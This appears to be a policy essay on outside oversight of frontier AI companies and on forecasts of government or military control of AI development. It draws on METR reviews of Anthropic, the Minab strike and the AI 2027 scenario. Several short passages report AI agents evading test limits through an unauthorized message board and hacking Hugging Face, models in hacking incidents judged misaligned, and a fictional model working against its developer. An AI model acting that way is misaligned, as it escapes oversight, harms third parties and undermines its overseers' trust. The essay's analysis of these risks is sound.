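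Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a filter that flags certain content) relevant to chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). No outsider had found the gap, and the company had not noticed it earlier.

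On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

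METR had far more access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent over eleven weeks inside the company, with a team the size of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

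In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the report's private version and considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore technically defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

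METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason. Either way, the public got a more accurate account within three months because an outsider had seen the private figures.

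But the public couldn't check METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and notes the few places where hidden information affected its conclusions.

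The change probably reflects the subject, because facts about how AI speeds up research are very valuable to competitors and will become more so as AI does more of the research. If companies keep redacting for this reason, outsiders will see less of the evidence as the danger grows.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods that speed up AI development could intensify the race that worries METR. But it justifies withholding the details from competitors, not from everyone. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report in November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee has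 little power over documents in California, whereas an American regulator could have a legal right to them.

Some critics doubt that METR can be a check on Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges replies that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

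That reply is correct, and the problem it raises is more serious than the friendships. METR published several findings unwelcome to Anthropic, so personal ties didn't keep it quiet. But it had no power to publish the evidence or make Anthropic act on it, and it lacked the protection of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss over an unfavourable report.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI hacking incident, thinks "auditing" is the wrong model for now. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. That would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She adds that companies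 mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents. Anthropic makes redactions because companies could learn methods for making AI more capable in the same way. At present, the company itself decides which information belongs in which category.

### Staff, critics and legislators

Employees can see mistakes that visiting evaluators miss. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention that month. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market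 Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

A resignation is a credible warning because the person gives up a valuable job to make it. But these warnings were broad judgements about the culture of whole companies, which outsiders can't easily check. Confidentiality agreements may prevent former employees from giving details, and former employees can't observe anything that happens after they leave.

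The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that employees who prioritize safety should resign. If many did, the companies would lose skills they need and might have to change, but if only the most worried staff left, the companies would carry on with fewer people willing to object. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, has stayed and said publicly that he puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Speaking out like this would be much harder if the employer could classify the subject. In a single national project, resigning would also mean giving up frontier research, because there would be no competitor to join.

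Outside critics have made companies retract statements. In a letter to Congress about the hacking incidents, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and played down the possibility that its models had misaligned goals. It later retracted this, and its September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation who had criticized the letter, among other things. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better, and wrote that a company of Anthropic's size should expect harsh criticism nearly every day. Calvin could criticize the letter because it and the incidents were public.

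Legislators can ask questions that companies would rather avoid, though they often start with little information. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In September the chair of Parliament's science committee was still asking a minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

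Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four companies to a hearing in October. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions for them, including whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents. A reporting duty would help legislators more than another hearing, because they can't ask about incidents they don't know about.

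### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

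Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but nobody has publicly established whether Claude contributed to this strike. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Anthropic can't see what military users ask an installed model, so his answer is plausible, but the company best able to fix a fault in Claude therefore had no way of knowing whether there was one.

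The bombing of the school made it obvious that something had gone wrong, but finding the cause required records that only the military and its contractors held. Officials passed some information to journalists, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. It may have fixed the problem internally, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

The missing findings matter because each suspected cause needs a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs to check its target lists more often. If warnings were ignored, more people may need the power to halt a strike. If people relied too much on AI, human review would need to be slower. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, so Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision is reassuring only if enough people had enough time to review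 each one.

The military has a legitimate reason not to reveal how it chooses targets during a war, but it could publish the cause of a mistake without revealing those methods. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military released a heavily redacted investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't fully explain the silence about Minab. Congress could demand the findings, and journalists can keep asking for them, but customers and competitors can't put pressure on an army.

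### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Prevention has to come first when a mistake can't be undone, because people can correct errors only if they survive them and keep the power to act on what they have learned. Nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them or a thief has copied them. A pathogen designed with a model's help could kill millions before anyone traced it, and a superintelligent system that escaped human control might prevent people from trying again. On a smaller scale, no inquiry can undo the deaths of the children killed in Minab.

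Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models separately, and argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in both cases. In its October review, METR found the section containing this argument far from adequate.

But prevention also depends on fallible human judgement. Officials who classify a model as safe may have misread a test, so they need someone who can detect their error before the model is released. When harm is irreversible, correction matters more before a decision because it can do less afterwards. Irreversibility also counts against some preventive measures. A government might merge all frontier development to avoid a disastrous accident, then find that the project's leaders had become too powerful to remove, which would permanently fail Popper's test.

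A delay is usually easier to reverse than a release, so one option is to let any of several bodies block a model. This would produce more false alarms. If three bodies each wrongly block a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them will block it about 27% of the time. That rate would be tolerable for publishing the weights of a model that might help build biological weapons, but far too high for a minor update to a chatbot. Putting a time limit on each block and requiring written reasons would reduce the harm from false alarms.

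### Evidence that someone else can check

The testing scheme in the June 2026 executive order has almost none of this duplication. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch an error.

The federation proposes putting independent assessors between the developers and the agencies. The Pentagon would choose some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would assess the models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government divides the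 work in a similar way when it approves cloud services for federal agencies.

This would remove the conflict of interest that hired auditors have, but create a different one. The centres depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and wants to use the models. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark was flawed. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors report their disagreements with the NSA directly to the intelligence committees, and by paying for some assessments from a budget the Pentagon doesn't control.

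The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, to publish criteria, based on what an organization does, for choosing the trusted partners that get early access. A bank that officials rejected could then compare itself with the criteria and with the banks they accepted. The criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer, so the usual argument for secrecy hardly applies.

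Wallsten proposes a different kind of check outside the government, a research institution of about fourteen scholars that would cost about $12 million a year and have an endowment its funders couldn't take back. It would study, among other things, whether safety rules change what companies do, and would investigate incidents to establish facts that all sides accept. No president could close it, and no company could end its contract. But Wallsten doesn't think it would need access to companies' models or data, and without access it couldn't have read what Anthropic redacted or what the Pentagon found at Minab.

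## How deeply the security agencies will become involved

How deeply the security agencies become involved matters because outsiders find it harder to check AI systems as the agencies take over more of the work. The most careful forecast gives about a one-in-three chance that the US government will lead the project that first builds a very powerful AI system, and about a one-in-six chance that a military or intelligence agency will be in charge. Both figures depend on a strict definition of a government-led project, which leaves out a good deal of power the agencies already have.

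### The 2025 forecasting workshop

Most predictions about a government AI project rest on the judgement of one or two writers. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) held a three-hour online workshop with eleven people. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and major AI companies.

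The organizers used a method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants first wrote their forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then read each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. Participants did not have to reach a consensus, and the organizers averaged the final forecasts.

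The forecasts concerned the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms and model designs ten times as fast. A research team using it would do in one week what would take ten weeks without any AI from after 2022. Participants had to assume that the system would first be built in the United States by the end of 2035.

A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired a copy of the finished model that it could use as it saw fit. A company could still do the daily work and keep its own copy.

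Two hypothetical cases show how strict this standard is. In the first, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and the president can halt the run, but never does. This doesn't count because the company keeps the model and the government never acquires it. In the second, a law makes companies hand over a copy of any model with important military abilities. This doesn't count either, because officials have no say during training.

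On average, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts at predicting events within the next year, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure. But the policy experts may understand Washington better, and there is little evidence that the forecasters' advantage extends to predictions a decade ahead.

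Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%, so they thought they might be missing a lot of relevant information.

The workshop divided the 34% among five forms of project:

| Form of project | Chance | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
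| Government-led consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | Officials wouldn't have to pick one winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build the system and would welcome the money | Officials would have to pick one winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The state could ban private research and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
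| Nationalization during the project | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand drastic action | Officials may not know which training run matters until it is over |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A rival's breakthrough could demand a quick response | Companies need no forcing to build it |

The 4% for nationalization covers only a government takeover of a company after the final project begins and before training finishes. The workshop would count an earlier takeover as a government laboratory, and it wouldn't count a later one at all. So the figure is not the probability that the United States will nationalize an AI company at some point.

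Participants who expected a project mostly cited national security, especially fear that China might catch up. On the other side, four people thought the government would rather support private companies than lead the work, and four thought the technology might arrive before a slow government could act. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a model after a company had built it. A tenfold gain in research speed is also less alarming than a cyber attack, and one participant expected companies to pass that point "without any government attention".

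The discussion changed few minds. Participants' first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their last ones, and their ranges stayed about as wide. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the question is very hard and that policymakers should prepare for both outcomes.

### The chance of military or intelligence control

Participants also gave a 46% chance that, if the government led a project, the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions about training and use. Their main argument was that the project would exist for national security. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and a military project might have to exclude foreign researchers, on whom the leading companies depend.

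Multiplying the two figures (0.34 × 0.46) gives about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence agency would run the project if the United States is first to build the system by 2035. There is about an 18% chance that a civilian agency would run it, and a 66% chance that the government wouldn't lead it.

The 16% is a rough estimate. The forecasters' averages imply about 11%, and the experts' imply about 21%. Using the ends of the 11–61% range instead of its middle gives 5% to 28%, before accounting for uncertainty in the 46%.

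The figure also doesn't measure how likely the security agencies are to become deeply involved in AI. In the other 84 futures, they could still test every important model, buy the best ones, vet the companies' staff and get releases delayed.

### How the choice of precedent drives the answer

During the workshop, the organizers showed participants data on 35 past American innovations, including the atomic bomb and the computer. They had sorted these into five groups, or reference classes, each sharing a feature with advanced AI, and worked out how often the government had led the project in each class, using the same strict definition.

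| Reference class | Government-led | What it has in common with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Important past AI systems | 23% | The same field and many of the same companies |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Uses across the whole economy |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | Both helpful and harmful uses |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | Great technical difficulty |
| Megaprojects | 78% | Enormous cost |

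The percentages differ so much because each feature affects who has a reason to pay. A technology with many commercial uses attracts private investors, so the government often leaves the funding to them. Investors are warier of a very difficult project that might produce nothing for years. Few companies in the past could afford a megaproject, which the researchers defined as one costing more than 0.1% of US GDP.

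Advanced AI fits all five classes, and the data don't show which matters most. The starting estimate would be 40% based on its status as the next general-purpose technology, or nearly 80% based on its cost. The researchers' statistical tool gave 59% when all five classes had equal weight, with a range of 21% to 88%.

Eight of the eleven participants said the data had led them to raise their forecasts, but the group still finished far below 59%. They were probably right to discount the megaprojects. Governments have led most megaprojects partly because nobody else could pay for them, but private companies can pay for AI. About $30 billion is 0.1% of US GDP, and the largest cloud companies expected to spend ten times that on infrastructure in 2025. But the low figure for past AI systems may also be misleading, since few of those systems had obvious military value.

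The data has other weaknesses. The 35 innovations are spread across five classes, so a few cases can change a percentage a lot. The researchers also left out technologies that several countries had developed, such as the steam engine and DNA sequencing. None of the 35 involved nationalization partway through, so the data provides little evidence of how likely that is.

People who argue from a single precedent have the same problem in a worse form, since comparing reference classes at least shows how much the conclusion depends on which one is chosen. Aschenbrenner writes that AGI will be "more like nukes than the internet", and the Manhattan Project naturally suggests state control. Sceptics of state control prefer the comparison with the internet, which spread largely through private companies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting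 AI policy.

### Aschenbrenner's timetable

Aschenbrenner is far more confident than the workshop. In Situational Awareness he calls a government project inevitable, whether or not it is good, and expects it to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the mood in Washington will become sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as a model hacking critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies might then push officials to act.

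His precedent is the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks before the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars. That period shows that governments can move suddenly, but it is an odd precedent for a state-run project, because the US government paid private companies to develop vaccines.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 came close to the frightening demonstration he described. The government responded with a voluntary testing scheme, much milder than the project he expected. He could reply that it will take more than one shock, and his deadline is still up to two years away.

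Two reviews reached similar verdicts earlier in the year. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) found in March that the government's response was behind Aschenbrenner's prediction. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the prediction "open" because national-security involvement was growing but no project existed. Anthropic's model Claude did much of the research for both, so they are weaker evidence than two independent human reviews would be.

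### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a month-by-month scenario of how the government might become involved. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Pentagon starts buying directly from OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, in late 2026. The following February the company shows officials a model it has withheld from the public, and the Defense Department sees the model's hacking ability as a critical advantage. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China then steals the model, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. By May everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance.

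In August the White House plans for the possibility that China catches up. It could use the Defense Production Act to take computing power from OpenBrain's American rivals and give it to OpenBrain, raising the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The government responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

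The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model. In the other, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Act to shut down the five trailing companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

This scenario probably wouldn't count as a government-led project in the workshop. OpenBrain's AI speeds up research on algorithms fourfold in March 2027 and 25-fold by August, so it passes the tenfold mark before the joint committee exists. The government gets deeply involved, but too late to have led the project to that point. One of the workshop participants' main reasons for doubt was also that the government would get involved too late.

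*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, does not predict full nationalization. It expects strong pressure for the government to step in once AI excels at cyberwarfare, and compares the AI companies' likely position to that of uranium miners, who stay private but handle something the state watches closely. This comparison has fit events in 2026 better than the Manhattan Project comparison has.

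### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had the lowest estimate. In autumn 2026 its users gave an 11% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI, up from 10% in late 2024 in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). The Fable order, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the NSA's new testing role therefore seem to have barely changed the forecast.

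In a related Metaculus forecast, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), the probability for governments was 13% when Anderson-Samways and Delaney cited it and 15% in mid-2025. These questions aren't limited to the United States or to systems built by 2035, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable with the workshop's 34%. But wording alone can't explain such a large gap, especially since the workshop's definition looks stricter.

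Metaculus users also expected someone to launch a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, with a median date of February 2028, and a general AI system to follow in November 2030. The forecasts suggest that many users expect a large state project to start but a company to build AGI first. They may also just reflect different people answering different questions. In late 2024, for example, users gave a nationalized organization a 12% chance of building the first AGI, slightly more than they gave a government project of any kind.

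### Leicht's case that securitization isn't inevitable

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht objected to the habit of treating the security agencies' takeover of AI as settled. He pointed out that the Pentagon's AI contracts were tiny by its standards. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked mostly about civilian benefits. China also seemed to be treating AI more like its car industry than its weapons programmes.

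Leicht gives commercial reasons for the state to stay out. Companies can sell each improvement in their models, so they don't need government money to make progress. Investors fund the datacentres because they expect profits, and they might stop if officials took charge. Competition already keeps the leading companies from becoming complacent. He also thought general-purpose models had much less military than economic value, since armed forces need greater reliability. That last point has held up poorly, because about a year later American forces were reportedly using a targeting system that ran Claude.

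The political barriers Leicht identified were a lack of money and of enthusiasm for state intervention. The technology executives in Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and leave their industry alone. Leicht accepted that an outside shock could overcome these barriers. But he thought free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates could form a coalition against securitization if they stopped assuming they had already lost.

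He suspected that some people predicted securitization because they would gain from it. Secret government contracts make a leading AI company harder for newcomers to displace. Defence technology firms can use the prediction to attract investors, and safety advocates may find that Republicans will accept rules for a strategic weapon that they would reject for a commercial product.

Other people then adapt to the forecast, which helps make it come true. Researchers reframe their proposals around national security, funders follow them, and officials hear fewer arguments for civilian control. Anderson-Samways and Delaney similarly worry that foreign governments might launch their own projects if they thought an American one was certain.

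Leicht thinks this would be a serious loss. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and could take decisions out of public debate. He also considers securitization irreversible, because agencies defend their budgets and contractors defend their contracts. The Commerce Department's retreat over Fable 5 after eighteen days shows that officials can reverse a single intervention, but it is weak evidence of whether the NSA would give up its new role.

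### Leicht's argument after 2026

His evidence that the military was hardly moving on AI is out of date. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". In October he announced Project Meridian and a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Turse, 2026, *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*). Trump has also floated an "AI Force" to help the industry and "watch over it" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*).

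The political barriers were weaker than Leicht thought. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now support government stakes in private companies. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that a partnership with AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". But government shareholdings don't put the security agencies in charge. Part of the coalition Leicht described also did have some influence, as when technology executives lobbied against the longer testing period in the draft executive order.

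It is hard to tell whether predictions helped bring any of this about. If they did, we might expect officials to act before AI gave them much reason to. The January memo fits that pattern, because it came three months before Mythos Preview. Singh (2026) notes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memo assumes an AI arms race without arguing that there is one. The testing scheme fits less well, because it followed within two months of Mythos Preview, and officials would probably have reacted to such a model whatever anyone had predicted.

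### The forecasts checked against events

The table compares the main forecasts with what had happened by early December 2026. One item, the Genesis Mission, is led by the Energy Department and aims to use AI to speed up scientific research. It could look like a government AI laboratory, but its purpose is not to build the leading model. By July, it had commitments of more than $5 billion for 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

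| Predicted involvement | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon buys directly from a leading AI company | *AI 2027*: late 2026 | Yes, from July 2025 |
| Officials examine a powerful model before the public can use it | *AI 2027*: February 2027 | Yes, through voluntary testing |
| Hacking ability leads the state to step in | Astral Codex Ten: no date | Yes, in June 2026 |
| Everyone working on the leading models needs a clearance | *AI 2027*: May 2027 | No, only people doing classified work |
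| The state plans to use the Defense Production Act against AI companies | *AI 2027*: August 2027 | Partly: the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |
| Officials and executives jointly oversee the leading company | *AI 2027*: October 2027 | No |
| A consortium builds the key system under state direction | Aschenbrenner: 2027–28; workshop: 14% by 2035 | No |
| One contractor builds it under state direction | Workshop: 9% by 2035 | No known case |
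| A government laboratory builds it | Workshop: 4% by 2035 | No |
| The state nationalizes a company during the project | Workshop: 4% by 2035 | No, though Trump discussed shareholdings |
| The state legally compels a company to build it | Workshop: 3% by 2035 | No |
| China begins to nationalize AI research | *AI 2027*: mid-2026 | No sign of it |

Most of the milder forms of involvement arrived early, but nobody has yet tried those that would put the state in charge of training. That doesn't refute Aschenbrenner or the workshop, because their deadlines haven't passed. The scenario has also been wrong so far about China, where the government still steers private companies.

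FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and events up to April, but some are weaker than they appear. One is the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act. In the scenario, the government plans to use the Act to strengthen the leading company, whereas the Pentagon threatened Anthropic to make it drop restrictions on military use. FutureSearch also compares the exclusion of Anthropic with the scenario's dismissal of individual safety sympathizers, which is more a thematic similarity than a successful prediction.

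Compared with the AI 2027 scenario, the politics seems to be moving faster than the technology. *AI 2027 Tracker* found in April that relations between the Pentagon and AI companies were developing earlier than in the scenario. In February, AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable AI progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. According to FutureSearch, two of the scenario's authors moved their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier in April, but still expected it later than in the scenario.

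This could make a government-led project more likely, because officials would have more time to organize one before AI research sped up tenfold. But officials have learned that they can test a model, buy it or take it off the market without running the company. If those powers give them most of what they want, they have less reason to take on the cost of a national project. The events of 2026 are therefore much better evidence about the chance of deep involvement than about the workshop's 34% figure.

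### Real power that the workshop didn't count

None of the government's powers over AI models in 2026 met both of the workshop's conditions. The testing scheme in the June executive order gives officials temporary access to models, but not ownership of them or control over when training starts or stops. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much more forceful, but it applied only to finished models.

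The slowed releases that Jim VandeHei reported in December also fall short of control over development. Even if the administration did hold back several models, it was acting on their release. The reported request to pause some encryption research would come closer to controlling development, but the NSA disputes reports of a pause, and making a request is different from having the authority to stop a training run.

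Military contracts come closer to meeting the workshop's other condition. The Pentagon can install a model on its own systems and, under "any lawful use" terms, use it for nearly anything the law allows. But it buys models that companies chose to train for their own reasons.

An agency can influence how a company develops a model without giving orders about development, because the company may change its training plans in response to powers that apply only later. The company has less reason to spend billions of dollars on a model if officials might keep that model off the market, and it may avoid training the model to refuse requests if those refusals could cost it military business.

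The government could also meet the workshop's definition by combining ordinary measures. Suppose Congress let a regulator decide when frontier training could start and when it had to stop, as a strong licensing law might, and another law gave the Pentagon a copy of each finished model to use as it saw fit. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that such a combination could count as a government-led project. The result might be hard to classify as military or civilian, because a civilian regulator would control the training while the Pentagon controlled its own copy. The companies would still have private owners and compete for customers, and the government would not need to announce a Manhattan Project.
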